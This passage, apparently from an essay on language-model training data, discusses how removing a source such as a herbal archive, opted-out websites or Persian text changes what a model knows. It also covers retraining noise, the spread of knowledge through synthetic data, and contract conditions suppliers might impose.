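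To stop a model from learning that Paris is in France, a developer would therefore have to remove far more than any one supplier owns. But a single source can matter a great deal for obscure facts. Oji and colleagues found that the subjects of their general facts had a median of 196,000 mentions in the English text, while subjects from the Persian-speaking world had a median of 284. They removed all Persian sentences about these subjects, then tested the model in Persian on facts it knew in English. It got 41.5 percent of the general facts right but only 25.0 percent of the Persian-related ones, no better than the model with no Persian training. Withdrawing the archive may barely affect what a model says about willow bark, yet remove nearly everything it knows about a plant that grows in one valley.

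Removing whole websites has had similar effects. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, leaving out sites that had opted out of crawling cut the training text by 8 percent, but the average score on ten tests of general knowledge didn't fall. It was 42.5 percent with those sites, 42.8 percent without them, and 42.6 percent when the researchers also left out 1,158 news publishers. One reason is that other sites republish the same text. Removing the opted-out sites reduced the share of training documents with a long verbatim match to the *New York Times* website by only about a quarter, from 0.354 to 0.267 percent.

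Apart from the gap in medical knowledge, the model trained without the opted-out sites was worse at handling facts from tables and lists. On 1,000 questions about details in *New York Times* articles, it scored 27.5 percent, and the model trained on everything scored 28.9 percent. The researchers count this as a loss of specific knowledge, but a difference of 14 questions could easily be due to chance.

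### When retraining gives a different answer

Chance is a general problem for these comparisons. Nadkarni and colleagues repeated runs from the same starting point, with the same text in the same order, and still got different results. They attribute the differences to small variations in how the work is distributed across chips. In one test, the 7-billion-weight model averaged 78 percent over three runs on unchanged text, with a standard deviation of about 5 points.

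With that much noise, a small leave-one-out effect takes many runs to measure. The difference between two averages of *k* runs each has a standard error of 5 × √(2/k) points. For a 3-point effect to equal two standard errors, the auditor would need about 23 runs with the archive and 23 without it. A 1-point effect would require 200 of each.

When Sindlinger and colleagues retrained their Wikipedia model without the supporting sentences, it lost about 260 facts. Their accuracy figures imply that it also gained about 160 that the full model had got wrong. They attribute such gains to interference between answers. For example, a model that has learned less about Warsaw may be less likely to name it as the Czech capital. But they trained each model only once, so some of the gains and losses may be due to chance.

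Averaging over many training runs solves this for a payment scheme, but not for a single answer. Suppose 90 of 100 models trained with the archive give a certain dose, as do 85 of 100 trained without it. The archive raises the chance of that answer by 5 percentage points, but patients use one model, and nobody can tell whether that model would have given the same dose without the archive.

### Knowledge passed from model to model

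Developers also train models on text that other models generated, known as *synthetic data*, or train one model to imitate another's answers. Suppose one developer trains model A on the archive and uses it to generate 100,000 health questions with answers, and a second developer trains model B on those. Model B may be able to describe the archive's remedies, including ones found in no other source, although its developer never had a copy of the archive.

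Every test that starts from model B's training files will miss the archive's influence. The archive isn't among those files, so an auditor can't remove it and compare the results, and its tags and credit lines disappeared when model A rewrote the content. To measure that influence, the auditor would have to retrain model A without the archive, have it write the questions and answers again, and then retrain model B on them. The two models may belong to different companies. Hutiri and colleagues warn that the original rights holders become untraceable in such second- and third-generation models. They add that once a model has learned from a work, developers can train its successors on synthetic data and no longer need the original.

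### Protecting only what is distinctive

One response is to limit a source's conditions to what is distinctive about it, such as its wording, its name and facts that few others report. If the archive is the only source that states a dose, its leave-one-out effect, Shapley value and presence score are all 1, so the choice of measure no longer matters. The results for obscure Persian subjects support this approach, because knowledge found in few sources largely disappears when those sources are removed.

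Under this approach, the archive keeps its right to credit for its own phrases and rare remedies. Faithful representation applies whenever an answer names the archive, however the model learned the content. Withdrawal covers only the distinctive material, not common knowledge. The review condition narrows the most, because it covers only doses that nobody else publishes. The model would give the willow-bark dose without review, which is hard to defend if the archive's aim is to protect patients.

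A distinctive item can also become common. If a blogger copies a rare remedy, or a model repeats it in synthetic data, the archive can lose its protection for that remedy. A contract could prevent this by fixing the list of distinctive items on the day the archive hands over its documents. The archive would still need a way to recognize those items in a model that learned them from copies, which is easy for a name but hard for a paraphrased dose.

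A source's distinctive contribution can also include more than individual facts. If one broadcaster supplies most of the available text in a small language, the model's ability to write that language depends on the broadcaster's text. Dai and colleagues' results suggest that this ability comes from a large number of ordinary sentences, so a rule that protects only rare facts and striking phrases would miss most of what the broadcaster contributed.

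### Covering a topic or a whole model

A condition can instead cover a topic, such as all herbal doses, or a whole model, as in the NIH rule on genomic data. It then applies regardless of which source an answer came from or how many sources taught the same thing. A contract can also extend a condition on one model to any model trained on synthetic data that the first model generated.

| Condition | Limited to distinctive material | Attached to a topic or model |
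|---|---|---|
| Credit | For the archive's name, wording and rare facts | Only in a list of the model's sources |
| Faithful representation | When an answer names the archive or gives a rare fact | Little help, since other sources may rightly differ |
| Review of doses | For doses only the archive gives | For every herbal dose |
| Withdrawal | For distinctive material | By blocking the topic or retiring the model |

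The main objection is that such a condition also controls what other suppliers taught the model. The encyclopedia may have published its dose for anyone to use, but the archive's reviewer would decide whether patients see it. Suppliers' conditions can also conflict. If two archives each insist that their own reviewer has the final say on herbal doses, the developer can't satisfy both when the reviewers disagree. These problems are worse when conditions cover a whole model, because a model with a million suppliers would have to meet the strictest supplier's conditions. Whole-model conditions seem practical only when one supplier matters enough to justify a separate model.

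An experiment could show how much a supplier gives up by protecting only distinctive material. Researchers would invent several hundred remedies and randomly assign each to one, two, five or twenty artificial archives, wording it differently in each archive. They would train a model on all the archives, retrain it without one of them, and repeat both steps enough times to average out random variation between runs. They would also train second-generation models on text the first models wrote.

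If removing the archive changed only answers about remedies that no other archive had, conditions limited to distinctive material would cover nearly everything the archive changed in the model. If removing it also changed answers about shared remedies, or about plants the archive never mentions, those conditions would miss part of its influence, and a condition on the topic would fit better. If the second-generation models still gave the archive's unique doses, without its name or wording, the archive would need a condition that stays attached to the model's output. Experiments so far have removed constructions, facts or groups of websites, but none has compared suppliers in this way.
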